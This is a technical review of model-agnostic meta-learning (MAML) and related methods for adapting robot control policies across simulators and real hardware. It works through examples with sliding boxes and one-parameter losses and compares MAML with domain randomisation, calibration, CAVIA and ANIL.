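# Model-agnostic meta-learning for policies that adapt across simulators and real deployments

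## The gap between training and deployment environments, and three ways to meet it

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) trains a neural network to adapt quickly to new problems. Ordinary training optimizes parameters for performance on the training problems, while MAML optimizes starting parameters so that a few updates on a little new data give good performance on a new problem. In robotics, the new problem is often a new environment. Engineers train a controller in simulation, where data is easy to collect and falls don't damage hardware, and then adapt it on a real machine or in a different simulator. They adapt it because a controller that works in one simulator often performs worse outside it.

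### Learning from reward

Controllers of this kind usually come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. For example, a robot arm might have to shove a box across a table so that it stops 50 cm away. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the positions and speeds of the arm and the box. An *action* is a command to the motors. The *dynamics* are the rule for how the state changes in response to an action, and they may be partly random. The *reward* is a number that scores each step, here higher the closer the box stops to the 50 cm mark.

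A *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions. It is usually a neural network with parameters $\theta$, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. A *rollout*, also called an episode or trajectory, is one complete trial. The *return* of a rollout $\tau$ is the sum of its rewards, $G(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. Training aims to find a policy with the highest expected return, $J(\theta)$.

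Many algorithms reach for that aim with the *policy gradient*, an estimate from $N$ rollouts of how $J$ changes with the parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G(\tau^i) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^i_t \mid s^i_t)$$

The inner gradient points in the direction that makes an action more likely, and the return scales the step in that direction. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a step along the whole expression raises the log-probability of actions that lead to high returns and lowers it for actions that lead to low ones. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives a simple example in which a return of +1 makes the chosen action more probable in that state and a return of −1 makes it less probable.

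The formula does not include the dynamics, so a robot can improve on a table with unknown friction, provided it can try things and score the results. However, the estimate is noisy because every action in a rollout gets credit for the whole return, including actions that had nothing to do with it. An estimate from a handful of rollouts can therefore point in the wrong direction. More rollouts reduce the noise in simulation, but running enough of them may not be practical on a real robot.

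### Why a simulator differs from reality, and from other simulators

The *sim-to-real gap* is the performance that a policy loses when it moves from its training simulator to reality. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the score in the simulator minus the score in reality, using the same metric. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this loss from the reality gap, which is the mismatch between the two environments. The distinction matters because a policy can lose very little performance when the simulator is wrong about things the task does not depend on, but even a small error can cause a large loss if training rewards behaviour that works only because of that error.

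The most obvious cause of mismatch is wrong parameters. Friction, mass and inertia are hard to measure and some of them drift, so an engineer who enters a friction coefficient of 0.3 for the table is partly guessing. Contact modeling is a more fundamental problem. Real materials deform under pressure, and friction varies with sliding speed, but developers keep computation fast by using single contact points, simplified friction laws, or springs and dampers. Simulators also advance time in small steps, and both the step size and the numerical method affect where the box ends up.

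According to Aljalbout and colleagues, most simulators assume that a motor delivers the commanded torque instantly, but real motors lag, gears have play, and drive electronics add hundreds of microseconds of delay. Simulators also often omit wear, heat, and the drop in battery voltage that leaves a motor short of torque during a fast movement.

The same list explains why simulators disagree. Their developers choose different contact models, time steps and numerical methods, so a box with the same mass and friction coefficient can come to rest in different places in two simulators. The resulting loss of performance when a policy is trained in one simulator and tested in another is a *sim-to-sim gap*. Researchers can also create a gap within a single simulator by changing the parameter values between training and testing. This is a milder test because the equations stay the same and a method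 only has to deal with incorrect parameter values.

*Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) distinguishes parameter errors, where a simulator uses wrong numbers, from structural errors, where its equations are wrong. Calibration can fix a wrong mass, but no parameter value will repair a simulator that leaves out the twisting of a cable. Engineers can look for either kind of error by replaying the same commands in simulation and on the hardware. They can tell the two apart by repeating the comparison at speeds and loads outside the data they used for fitting. For example, if friction varies with speed, one constant coefficient might fit the slow slides but fail on the fast ones.

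### When no single policy suits every table

$J_M(\theta)$ is the expected return of the policy in environment $M$. An *environment family* is a set of environments, with a probability $p(M)$ for each. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, note that environments in a family commonly share their states and actions and may differ in reward, dynamics and starting states. The useful case for the sim-to-real problem is the one where only the dynamics change, and states, actions and reward stay the same. For example, the box has to reach the same mark on every table, but some tables are more slippery than others.

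Suppose the arm is equally likely to face a table with a friction coefficient of 0.2 or one with 0.6, and the policy's observations don't reveal which. It gets one shove per rollout. A box that leaves the hand at speed $v$ slides a distance of $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is the acceleration of gravity. To slide 50 cm, the box needs a speed of about 1.4 metres per second on the slick table and 2.4 on the rough one. Let the return be minus the squared miss, in units of 10 cm. The single speed with the best average return is about 1.5 metres per second, which sends the box 10 cm too far on the slick table (a return of −1) and leaves it 30 cm short on the rough one (−9). Further training cannot improve on that average of −5, because the two tables require different actions and the policy receives the same observations on both.

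The conflict comes from the task as much as from the friction. If the arm could keep its hand on the box and push until the box reached the mark, one policy would do well on both tables with little adaptation. A policy needs to adapt to hidden differences only when they change the best action.

Beck and colleagues describe the general problem as one in which the environment's identity is a hidden part of the state. The best policy then generally has to use the history of what has happened, or a summary of it. Here, one shove provides most of the missing information, because the friction can be inferred from where the box stops.

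### Three responses

**Train one robust policy.** In *domain randomisation*, engineers vary the simulator's properties during training and look for the one policy with the best average over all of them:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p}\left[J_M(\theta)\right]$$

The compromise shove of 1.5 metres per second solves this problem for the two tables. The method needs no data from the target, and it has worked on real pushing tasks. In *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, He and Xu (2026) describe work from 2018 in which Peng and colleagues varied mass, friction, damping and latency in simulation and then pushed objects with a real robot without further tuning. He and Xu also describe a four-legged robot from the same year for which varying the dynamics was not enough, and Tan and colleagues first had to improve the simulator's model of the motors. Ranges that are too wide produce cautious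 policies, and a range that contains the true value helps little if training almost never samples near it.

In **calibration**, also called system identification, engineers record real trajectories, fit the simulator's parameters until it reproduces them, and then train the policy in the fitted simulator. Rough estimates can be good enough. If the true friction is 0.6 and the fit gives 0.55, a shove that is perfect in simulation leaves the real box about 4 cm short, compared with 30 cm for the compromise policy. But the recordings must contain the right events. *Physical AI* gives the example of a grasp that never slips, which reveals little about sliding friction. Different combinations of motor strength and payload can also produce nearly the same motion, which makes them hard to tell apart. If the error is structural, engineers can train a network to correct the simulator's output or inputs,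 but the correction may fit only the motions in the recordings.

Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared these two responses on a pendulum control task, using a second simulator in place of the real system. The training simulator started with a mass and length of 1.0 each, while the hidden true values were 2.0 and 1.5. They varied the number of calibration rollouts on the target and the width of the randomisation, with ten training runs per setting. The policy's return, where values nearer zero are better, was −771 with no target data, −344 with ten calibration rollouts and −337 with fifty. Randomising over the whole plausible range, which included the true values, gave only −749.

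The calibration was also far from exact. After fifty rollouts, the average error in the two parameters had fallen only from 1.12 to 0.64, but the policy still performed about as well as any in the study.

The result is strong, but the case was easy. Two numbers were unknown, and both simulators ran the same equations, so there was no structural error for randomisation to compensate for. Rizvi and Tomar acknowledge this, and add that their widest ranges included pendulums the motor could barely control and may have needed longer training. The finding supports measuring whatever parameters can be measured, but it doesn't show what to do when a contact model has the wrong structure.

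Engineers can **adapt the policy on the target**, accepting that the simulator is wrong and letting experience in the target environment change the policy's behaviour. If the arm shoves the box and the box stops short, the arm shoves harder next time. The policy can adapt by updating its parameters, as in MAML or ordinary fine-tuning, or by keeping them fixed and using a memory of recent events. Neither method requires anyone to identify the property that differs, which makes both attractive when the simulator's error is structural.

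Adaptation has requirements that the other two responses can avoid. Updating parameters by policy gradient requires a reward on the target, and rewards in simulation often rely on information that the real robot's sensors don't supply, such as exact contacts. The robot must also act before it has adapted, and a bad first shove can break something. He and Xu observe that methods for learning to adapt also rely on training environments that cover the kinds of variation the robot will meet later.

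These approaches can be combined. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend reducing the mismatch as far as possible, then training the policy to cope with what remains. For the two tables, that would mean measuring friction roughly, training on a narrow range of values around the estimate, and leaving the last few centimetres to adaptation.

### Measuring what adaptation adds

Let $M^*$ be the target environment, $\theta$ the parameters on arrival there and $\theta'$ the parameters after adaptation. Three quantities then describe the outcome:

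- *Zero-shot performance* is $J_{M^*}(\theta)$, the return on the target before any adaptation there.
- *Adapted performance* is $J_{M^*}(\theta')$, the return on the target after adaptation.
- *Adaptation gain* is $J_{M^*}(\theta') - J_{M^*}(\theta)$. Some papers call it the "adaptation gap", which is unfortunate, since a large one is good news.

On the rough table, the compromise policy has a zero-shot performance of −9. If a few trial shoves reduce its miss to 10 cm, its adapted performance is −1 and its gain is 8. A policy from a well-calibrated simulator might start at −1 and stay there, with the same final result but a gain of zero. So gain alone is not enough to rank methods, and a poor starting point makes a large gain easier to get.

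Adapted performance is hard to interpret without knowing how many target rollouts the policy used and whether the returns during those rollouts count. Beck and colleagues distinguish applications that allow an initial period of exploration whose returns don't count from those in which the agent must perform from its first step. The first kind favours riskier behaviour. He and Xu ask for a fair baseline in which a learner trains on the target alone with the same budget. If the transferred policy does worse than this baseline, training in simulation hurt its performance.

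"Zero-shot" usually means that nobody fine-tuned the policy on the target robot. *Physical AI* points out that engineers may still have used real data to fit the simulator, rebuild the scene, train the vision system or choose which version of the policy to deploy. A zero-shot policy that needed fifty calibration rollouts has used as much robot time as one that adapts over fifty rollouts.

### From 2017 to 2026

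Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced MAML in 2017. Tests on real robots soon followed. Nagabandi and colleagues adapted a learned dynamics model in work released in 2018, Arndt and colleagues adapted the policy of an arm that hits a hockey puck in 2019, and Song and colleagues adapted a walking robot in 2020. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Zhao, Peña Queralta and Westerlund, 2020) lists meta-learning as one of five main methods for crossing the gap, but only one of the 21 entries in its table of notable work, the hockey puck study, used MAML.

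Later surveys classify meta-learning differently. Aljalbout and colleagues list it as a way to overcome the gap, but their best-known example of an adaptive policy is rapid motor adaptation, in which a network infers the properties of the environment from recent experience while the policy's parameters stay fixed. Da and colleagues sort the methods for mismatched dynamics into five families, none of which is meta-learning. Liu and David list meta-learning in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026), but their example of MAML is an image classifier, and for robots they describe policies with memory. He and Xu (November 2026) place MAML under transfer between tasks and date its generation of methods to 2017–2021. Their examples of adaptation at deployment all use a history of observations.

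Adaptation on the target is therefore still a standard response to the gap, but gradient updates have become the less common form of it. Popularity is weak evidence of which form works better. He and Xu note that systems often combine randomisation, simulator correction and adaptation, and that separating their contributions would take matched experiments that remove one method at a time.

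## How MAML trains a starting policy

MAML trains a *starting policy* to maximise the average return after a little further training in each environment, whereas domain randomisation maximises the average return before any further training. Engineers adapt the starting policy many times in simulation, measure how well the adapted policy performs, and adjust the starting parameters to improve that performance. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) presented MAML in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* as a method for any model that gradient descent can train, and tested it on curve fitting, image classification and simulated robots.

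### The training loop

Papers on MAML usually work with a loss, where lower is better. For a policy, the loss in environment $M$ is minus the expected return, $L_M(\theta) = -J_M(\theta)$. The algorithm has two step sizes, $\alpha$ for adapting to one environment and $\beta$ for changing the starting policy. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Sample a batch of environments from the family, for example 20 simulated tables with different friction.
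2. In each environment $M_i$, run $K$ rollouts of the current starting policy.
3. Take an *inner step*. Estimate the policy gradient from those $K$ rollouts and use it to make an adapted copy of the parameters, $\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_{M_i}(\theta)$.
4. Run new rollouts in $M_i$ with the adapted copy.
5. Take an *outer step*. Use the new rollouts from all the environments to change the starting parameters, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_{M_i}(\theta_i')$. Then discard the adapted copies and go back to step 1.

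Step 4 needs new rollouts because the old ones only show how the policy behaved before it changed. New rollouts also help when early success was luck. If two of the arm's shoves happened to go well for reasons unrelated to friction, an inner step might reinforce the wrong behavior, and new rollouts would expose the mistake. To take more than one inner step, the algorithm repeats steps 2 and 3 with new rollouts each time.

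On the target, an engineer runs only steps 2 and 3. These are ordinary policy-gradient training, so MAML contributes only the starting policy. The engineer can keep updating the policy until the rollout budget runs out.

The method does most of its training in simulation. In their locomotion tests, Finn and colleagues sampled 40 tasks per round, usually ran 20 rollouts for each task's inner step, and trained for up to 500 rounds. The inner steps alone could therefore use 400,000 simulated rollouts. Adapting the trained policy to a new task took 20 rollouts per update.

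### Why a second derivative appears

For one inner step, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p}\left[L_M\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_M(\theta)\big)\right]$$

Setting $\alpha$ to zero makes this the domain randomisation objective. When $\alpha$ is positive, training updates $\theta$ but evaluates only the adapted parameters, so the returns of the first $K$ rollouts don't count towards the objective.

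Consider a single parameter and a single environment. The inner step is $\theta' = \theta - \alpha L'(\theta)$, and by the chain rule the outer gradient is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta} L(\theta') = L'(\theta') \cdot \frac{d\theta'}{d\theta} = L'(\theta')\,\big(1 - \alpha L''(\theta)\big)$$

The term $L'(\theta')$ is the slope of the loss at the end of the inner step. The factor in brackets is how far that end point moves per unit change in the start. It contains a second derivative because the length of the inner step depends on the slope at the start, which changes as the start moves.

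For example, suppose the second derivative is 4 and the inner step size is 0.2. Moving the start right by 0.1 raises the slope there by 0.4, so the inner step goes 0.08 further left and the end point moves by only 0.02. In an environment with a sharply curved loss, then, the inner step cancels most of any change in the start.

With many parameters, the factor becomes the matrix $I - \alpha \nabla^2 L_M(\theta)$. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) show in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* that several inner steps produce a product of such matrices, one per step. A policy with 10,000 parameters has 100 million second derivatives, but the software doesn't have to compute each one. It needs only the product of the matrix and the gradient, which takes one additional backward pass through the network. When the data are rollouts, both gradients are noisy estimates, and the usual way of computing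 the outer gradient is also biased.

*First-order MAML* replaces the factor with 1, so the outer gradient is just $\nabla L_M(\theta')$. It still measures the slope after adaptation, which is what separates it from training on the average loss. (Evolutionary MAML avoids derivatives altogether, by comparing the total rewards of perturbed policies.)

Finn and colleagues tested the first-order version on an image-classification benchmark. With one example per class, it reached 48.07% accuracy, compared with 48.70% for full MAML, and sped up the network computation by about a third. With five examples per class, the two were practically equal in accuracy. They suggest that the kind of network they used is almost linear over short distances, which would make the second derivatives small. They did not try the first-order version on a policy.

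*On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar, 2019) proves that full MAML can get as close as desired to a point where its outer gradient is zero, while the first-order shortcut may stop short. The remaining error grows with the inner step size and with how much the gradients differ between tasks. The shortcut is therefore least reliable when the environments vary widely and the inner steps are large.

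### Two environments worked through

Suppose a policy has one parameter, and the family contains two equally likely environments:

$$L_A(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2 \qquad L_B(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4\,(\theta - 1)^2$$

The ideal parameter is 0 in A and 1 in B, and an error of a given size produces four times as much loss in B as in A. The inner step size is 0.2, and the gradients are exact.

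The average loss is smallest where the slopes of the two losses, $\theta$ in A and $4(\theta - 1)$ in B, add up to zero. This happens at $\theta = 0.8$, which is close to B's ideal of $\theta = 1$ because an error of the same size adds more loss in B than in A.

*Full MAML.* An inner step in A takes $\theta$ to $\theta - 0.2\theta = 0.8\theta$, so 80% of the error remains. In B, the distance to the ideal shrinks from $\theta - 1$ to $0.2(\theta - 1)$, so only 20% remains. The summed loss after adaptation is

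$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8\theta)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4\,\big(0.2(\theta - 1)\big)^2 = 0.32\,\theta^2 + 0.08\,(\theta - 1)^2$$

Its derivative, $0.64\theta + 0.16(\theta - 1)$, is zero at $\theta = 0.2$.

First-order MAML uses the slopes after adaptation, which are $0.8\theta$ in A and $4 \times 0.2(\theta - 1) = 0.8(\theta - 1)$ in B. They cancel at $\theta = 0.5$.

| Training method | Start $\theta$ | Summed loss before adaptation | Summed loss after one inner step |
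|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.208 |
| First-order MAML | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.10 |
| Full MAML | 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.064 |

Full MAML starts with more than three times the loss of the average-loss solution, but after the inner step its loss is less than a third of that solution's. The first-order version achieves three quarters of the improvement. MAML puts the start near A's solution because a single gradient step reduces the loss on A only slightly, and it relies on the inner step to reduce the loss on B. Fallah and colleagues describe this as a general tendency, in which the best MAML start is closer to the solutions of tasks that are likely and hard to solve by gradient descent.

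So MAML accepts worse zero-shot performance in exchange for better performance after adaptation. If the policy can't adapt because the target has no reward signal or no time for trials, 0.8 was the better choice.

The same thing happens with the slick and rough tables. The compromise shove is close to the slick table's ideal because stopping distance is more sensitive to speed on that table. For the same reason, one update can correct a large overshoot on the slick table but barely improves a weak shove on the rough one. With a suitable step size, MAML would therefore produce a start much nearer the rough table's ideal of 2.4 metres per second. At 2.1 metres per second, the first shove on the slick table would send the box about 1.1 metres, more than twice the intended distance.

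*Reptile*, a simpler method from Nichol and colleagues, trains on one task for several steps and then moves the starting policy part of the way towards the result. With one step per task, this minimises the average loss, so it gives 0.8 in the example. Two steps give 0.73, and as the number of steps grows, the result approaches 0.5, halfway between the two ideals.

### When the start makes a difference

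If A and B had equally curved losses, minimising the average loss and MAML would both choose 0.5, and MAML's extra computation would bring no benefit. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, proved a more general result for linear regression with a mixture of easy and hard tasks. MAML gains substantially over ordinary training only if the tasks differ in how fast gradient descent solves them, and if the solutions of the hard tasks lie close together and far from the centre of the easy tasks' solutions. Their analysis and numerical tests suggest that this also holds for two-layer networks. Families of simulated robots are not designed to meet these conditions, so MAML's advantage over ordinary pretraining needs to be measured for each family.

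Unlike the model in the one-parameter example, a neural network can produce the same outputs with many different parameter settings. Nichol and colleagues illustrate this with sine waves of random height and phase, where a network sees a few points of one wave and has to predict the rest. The waves average to zero everywhere, so training on the average loss teaches the network to output zero. A network trained with MAML also outputs roughly zero before adaptation, but its internal features let a few gradient steps turn the flat line into the right wave.

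In their version of this test, Finn and colleagues gave the networks five points. After one update, the mean squared error was 0.67 for MAML and 2.41 for a network pretrained on all the waves. After ten updates, it was 0.35 for MAML and 2.19 for the pretrained network. Choosing a starting point that adapts well therefore doesn't always reduce zero-shot performance, because two networks can behave identically before any update and still differ greatly in how they respond to the first one.

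### The 2017 robot experiments

Finn and colleagues tested policies on three simulated bodies: a point that moves around a square, a two-legged "cheetah" confined to a plane, and a four-legged "ant". The point had to reach a goal position. The cheetah and the ant had to run either in a set direction, forward or backward, or at a set speed of up to 2 for the cheetah and 3 for the ant. The policy could not observe the goal and had to infer it from the reward.

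The policy network had two hidden layers of 100 units. Training used a single inner step of size 0.1. The outer step used trust-region policy optimisation, which limits how far one update can change the policy's behaviour. During testing, halving the step size after the first update gave better results. Each update used 20 rollouts of 200 time steps, or 40 rollouts for the ant's direction task. Each test update for the point used 40 rollouts of at most 100 steps.

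They compared MAML with three baselines. One policy trained on all the goals and then fine-tuned on the new one, another started from random parameters, and an "oracle" received the goal as an extra input. The team tuned the step sizes of the fine-tuned baselines by hand. MAML adapted much faster than pretraining or random parameters, and pretraining was sometimes worse than starting from scratch. The average returns for two of the tests were:

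| Updates on the new goal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal position | −40.41 | −11.68 | −3.33 | −3.23 |
| Cheetah, direction | −50.69 | 293.19 | 313.48 | 315.65 |

The cheetah's starting policy was useless before adaptation, but one update on 20 rollouts raised its return nearly to the final level. Both policies kept improving after the first update, although training had optimised them for only one.

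These experiments varied goals, directions and speeds but not the dynamics, so they don't test a simulator gap. The cheetah's legs responded to the motors the same way in training and testing, so what the policy had learned about how to run still held. Across a simulator gap, that knowledge may be wrong. The 2017 paper's definition of a task allows the dynamics to vary, but none of its robot experiments varied them. *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (Atamuradov, 2025) describes the early tests as variations in dynamics or goal positions, which is inaccurate for the 2017 tests.

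The direction test also has only two tasks, so the policy was trained on both. These tasks require opposite behaviour, so a policy that isn't given the goal gains nothing on average by running either way, which makes pretraining a very weak baseline. A change in friction usually requires more or less of the same behaviour, so a policy pretrained on many friction values would probably be a much stronger baseline.

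A family of tasks can also be too varied for MAML. Atamuradov trained MAML on ML10, part of the Meta-World benchmark, in which a simulated arm learns different skills such as opening a door or sweeping an object. The final success rate was 21.0% on the training skills and 13.2% on five held-out ones. Among the held-out skills, closing a door reached 42%, probably because opening one was a training skill. Pulling a lever and placing an object on a shelf stayed at 0%. On two of the held-out skills, returns fell after the first update.

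This study was small and compared MAML only with an untrained network, but a larger benchmark paper supports the same conclusion. *Meta-World+* (2025) reports modest results on ML10 for both MAML and a recurrent policy, with no statistically significant difference between them. It also reports that current methods do better when the skill stays the same and only its parameters vary. A range of friction values is closer to that easier case, so the modest ML10 scores are no reason to expect failure across a simulator gap.

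### Learning the step size, or adapting fewer parameters

The inner step size matters as much as the start. In environment B above, a step size of 0.25 would reach the ideal parameter exactly from any start. A step size of 0.5 would overshoot to the other side and leave the loss unchanged, and a larger one would increase the loss. Training can also tune the step size, because the adapted loss varies smoothly with it, as it does with the start. If the outer step adjusted both numbers in the example, the best result would be a start of 0 and a step size of 0.25. That start is already ideal for A, and one step from it reaches the ideal for B, so the loss after adaptation is zero in both.

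Meta-SGD, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2017, learns a separate step size for every parameter, so training can make some parts of the network change quickly and hold others nearly still. The drawback is that this adds many parameters, as Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues point out in *Fast Context Adaptation via Meta-Learning* (2019). On the same one-example image benchmark, Meta-SGD reached 50.47% accuracy and MAML reached 48.70%, with overlapping error margins.

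Zintgraf and colleagues took the opposite course and reduced what adaptation can change. Their method, CAVIA, gives the policy a short list of extra inputs called *context parameters*, $\phi$. They begin at zero in every environment, and the inner step updates nothing else:

$$\phi_i' = 0 - \alpha \nabla_\phi L_{M_i}(\phi, \theta)\big|_{\phi = 0}$$

The outer step then changes the ordinary network weights $\theta$ so that the policy performs well with the adapted inputs. On the target, $\theta$ stays fixed and only the context parameters change. Meta-training determines how each context parameter affects the policy.

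In the cheetah tests, CAVIA updated 50 context parameters, while MAML updated more than 10,000. CAVIA had the higher return on both the direction and speed tasks after one update, but MAML caught up on the speed task after three updates. In the sine-wave test, CAVIA had an error of 0.84 with one context parameter and 0.21 with two, which is the number of properties that vary between the waves. Adding more parameters hardly helped. CAVIA also tolerated a very wide range of inner step sizes in this test, while MAML worked well only in a narrow range. CAVIA is more tolerant because the outer step can rescale the weights that connect the context parameters to the rest of the network.

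Finn and colleagues had tried an earlier version of the idea, adapting only a vector of extra inputs, but it failed. On the cheetah's direction task, the return was −44.08 after one update and −42.50 after three. They learned the vector's starting value, while Zintgraf and colleagues argue that fixing that value at zero makes training more flexible. Zintgraf and colleagues also used an inner step size of 10 for the cheetah, a hundred times the 0.1 in the 2017 protocol, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed to the improvement.

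A robot with unknown friction and payload might be able to adapt by changing only a few parameters, which are easier to estimate from a handful of rollouts than ten thousand. But the fixed weights must already encode every behaviour the target requires. That assumption is reasonable when the target's friction lies within the training range, but riskier when the simulator's contact model is wrong.

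### Fast learning or reused features

CAVIA's success raises the question of why MAML works. The 2017 paper offered two explanations. The starting parameters might be unusually sensitive, so small updates substantially change the network's behaviour. Or the network might already compute features that suit every task, so adaptation only has to combine them differently.

Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, tried to distinguish between these explanations using image classifiers. They trained networks with ordinary MAML, then let only the last layer change during adaptation. Accuracy fell slightly, from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. They also compared each layer's activity before and after adaptation, on a scale where 1 means identical. The earlier layers scored above 0.9 and the last layer below 0.5. Both results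 support the feature-reuse explanation.

ANIL, short for "almost no inner loop", removes the inner step from the earlier layers during training as well. It matched MAML on most of the image tests, and each training iteration ran about 1.7 times as fast.

Meta-training still matters when adaptation mostly reuses existing features. When Raghu and colleagues measured the quality of the features alone, MAML's features gave 48.4% accuracy, against 39.7% for those from ordinary training on all the classes. Features from a network trained on every task at once with a shared last layer gave 26.5%, which was worse than random features. Even if the earlier layers barely change on the target, rehearsing the adaptation during training seems to be what makes their features good.

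The evidence for policies is much thinner. Raghu and colleagues compared the average returns of MAML and ANIL on three of the 2017 tasks, with three training runs each:

| Task | MAML | ANIL |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, direction | 170.4 ± 21.0 | 363.2 ± 14.8 |
| Cheetah, speed | −139.0 ± 18.9 | −120.9 ± 6.3 |
| Point, goal position | −20.3 ± 3.2 | −20.1 ± 2.3 |

ANIL did at least as well as MAML on every task, and far better on direction. However, the MAML figure for direction is well below the 293 that the 2017 paper reports after one update. Raghu and colleagues used a different implementation and suggest that results vary a lot between runs. Their table shows that changing the last layer can be enough for these tasks. Because they did not repeat the freezing and similarity tests on policies, it doesn't show whether the earlier layers of a MAML policy stay the same when they are free to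 change.

The thesis *Insights into Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on Reinforcement Learning Tasks* partly filled that gap by comparing the two methods on Meta-World and examining how the networks changed during adaptation. MAML beat the baselines, but there was little sign of rapid learning, which again supports reuse.

In other work on image classifiers, Goerttler and Obermayer (2021) partly agree that reuse dominates, but they found in *Exploring the Similarity of Representations in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* that the inner steps changed the network's representations more broadly than meta-training did. *Meta-ticket* (2022) discusses BOIL, which reverses ANIL by freezing the last layer and adapting the earlier ones. BOIL outperformed both MAML and ANIL when the test images came from a different dataset than the training images. Relying on reused features may therefore be a weakness when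 the target differs in kind from everything in training.

That case matters most for a simulator gap, but none of these studies varied a robot's dynamics. It seems plausible that features learned for sliding a box at one friction would also work at another, since the same positions and speeds matter. If the real box tips or sticks in ways the simulator never produced, the earlier layers may lack suitable features to reuse. An engineer can check this before using the robot by adapting the same starting policy twice in a second simulator, once updating the whole network and once updating only the last layer, and comparing the returns.

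## Choosing the simulated environments to train on

For both MAML and domain randomisation, an engineer has to define the environment family by deciding which simulator properties to vary, how widely, with what probabilities, and which environments to hold out for testing. Mehta, Deleu and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe performance as extremely sensitive to this choice. If the family is too wide, the policy can't specialise even after many updates, and if it is too narrow, the policy adapts poorly just outside it.

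### Which properties to vary

A property should vary across the family if its value on the target is uncertain and affects which action is best. Friction meets both conditions for the single shove. An engineer can check the second condition by training one policy at each end of the property's range and testing each at the opposite end. If neither loses much return, one policy can probably cover the whole range.

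Adaptation cannot help when a single set of parameters $\theta^*$ gives the lowest possible loss in every environment. These parameters also minimise the average loss, which is the objective of domain randomisation. The gradient of every loss is zero at $\theta^*$, so the inner step leaves the parameters unchanged, and no other starting point can reach a lower loss after adaptation. $\theta^*$ is therefore optimal for both MAML and domain randomisation, but MAML takes more computation. MAML may also do slightly worse on the target, because a gradient estimated from a few rollouts is rarely exactly zero and the update pushes the policy away from the optimum.

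MAML may often have little advantage over domain randomisation on families with varied dynamics. *Modeling and Optimization Trade-off in Meta-learning* (Gao and Sener, 2020) compared the two methods on eight families, using the same number of simulator steps for both, and then gave each policy up to five updates on new environments. Domain randomisation did as well as MAML or better on the two families that varied the physical parameters of a hopping or walking robot. MAML had a clear advantage only on the cheetah's speed task and on ML10, the Meta-World set of different arm skills, and only after long training and at least one update.

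This is partly because MAML is harder to train. It uses half its samples for the inner steps, and its outer gradient is noisier. In the theoretical bounds that Gao and Sener cite, halving the gradient at the end of training takes 16 times as many samples for domain randomisation and 64 times as many for MAML. More simulation might therefore have changed some of the results. But with a fixed budget, it makes sense to run domain randomisation first and see how much the return could still improve.

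Every extra property that varies makes the family of simulated environments harder to cover. With five values per property, two properties give 25 combinations and ten give almost ten million.

### Parameters and structure

Like simulator errors, differences between training environments can be in parameters, such as mass, friction and motor delay, or in structure, such as a different contact solver, a deformable object instead of a rigid one, or another physics engine. Changing a parameter takes one line of code, while adding a second engine can mean rebuilding the robot model and the task.

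Varying a simulator parameter can compensate for a structural error in the simulator if some value of the parameter has the same effect on the task as the error. Suppose real friction rises with speed, but the simulator uses a constant coefficient. A constant of 0.30 might give the right stopping distance for slides of 50 cm, so training on a family of simulated tables that includes 0.30 prepares the policy well. If the task also includes slides of 2 metres, those might need a constant of 0.35, and then no single constant matches the real table at both distances.

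It is sometimes more useful to randomise a parameter other than the one that differs in reality. Ren, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *AdaptSim*, had a robot arm push two bottles of the same shape but different mass so that they slid to a target. The real bottles consistently travelled different distances, but mass didn't affect sliding distance in the simulator, so randomising it would not have taught the policy to handle the difference. Randomising friction does vary the distance in simulation. The heavy bottle also turned as it slid because its base was slightly uneven, and changing one friction coefficient for the whole table can't reproduce this turning.

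If a real spatula bends against the table and the simulated one is rigid, varying the friction gives the policy no practice with bending. The engineer can then also vary the structure of the simulated environments, for example by adding a second contact model, several time steps or alternative shapes. Ren and colleagues simulated pieces of food as either ellipsoids or cylinders. For thin slices of cucumber, their method selected ellipsoids, and the resulting policy scooped up the real slices in 60% of trials. A calibration method that tried to match the observed motion selected cylinders, which look more like the slices, and its policy failed completely.

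### How widely to vary them

A wide family of environments is more likely to include one like the target, but the environments may also vary so much that one starting point works well for none of them. With the sliding tables, the curvature of the squared-miss loss near the correct speed is proportional to $1/\mu$, so the loss is most sharply curved on the slickest table. If the inner step size is exactly right for that table, one step on the roughest table removes only a fraction $\mu_{\min}/\mu_{\max}$ of the error in speed, which is a third when friction ranges from 0.2 to 0.6.

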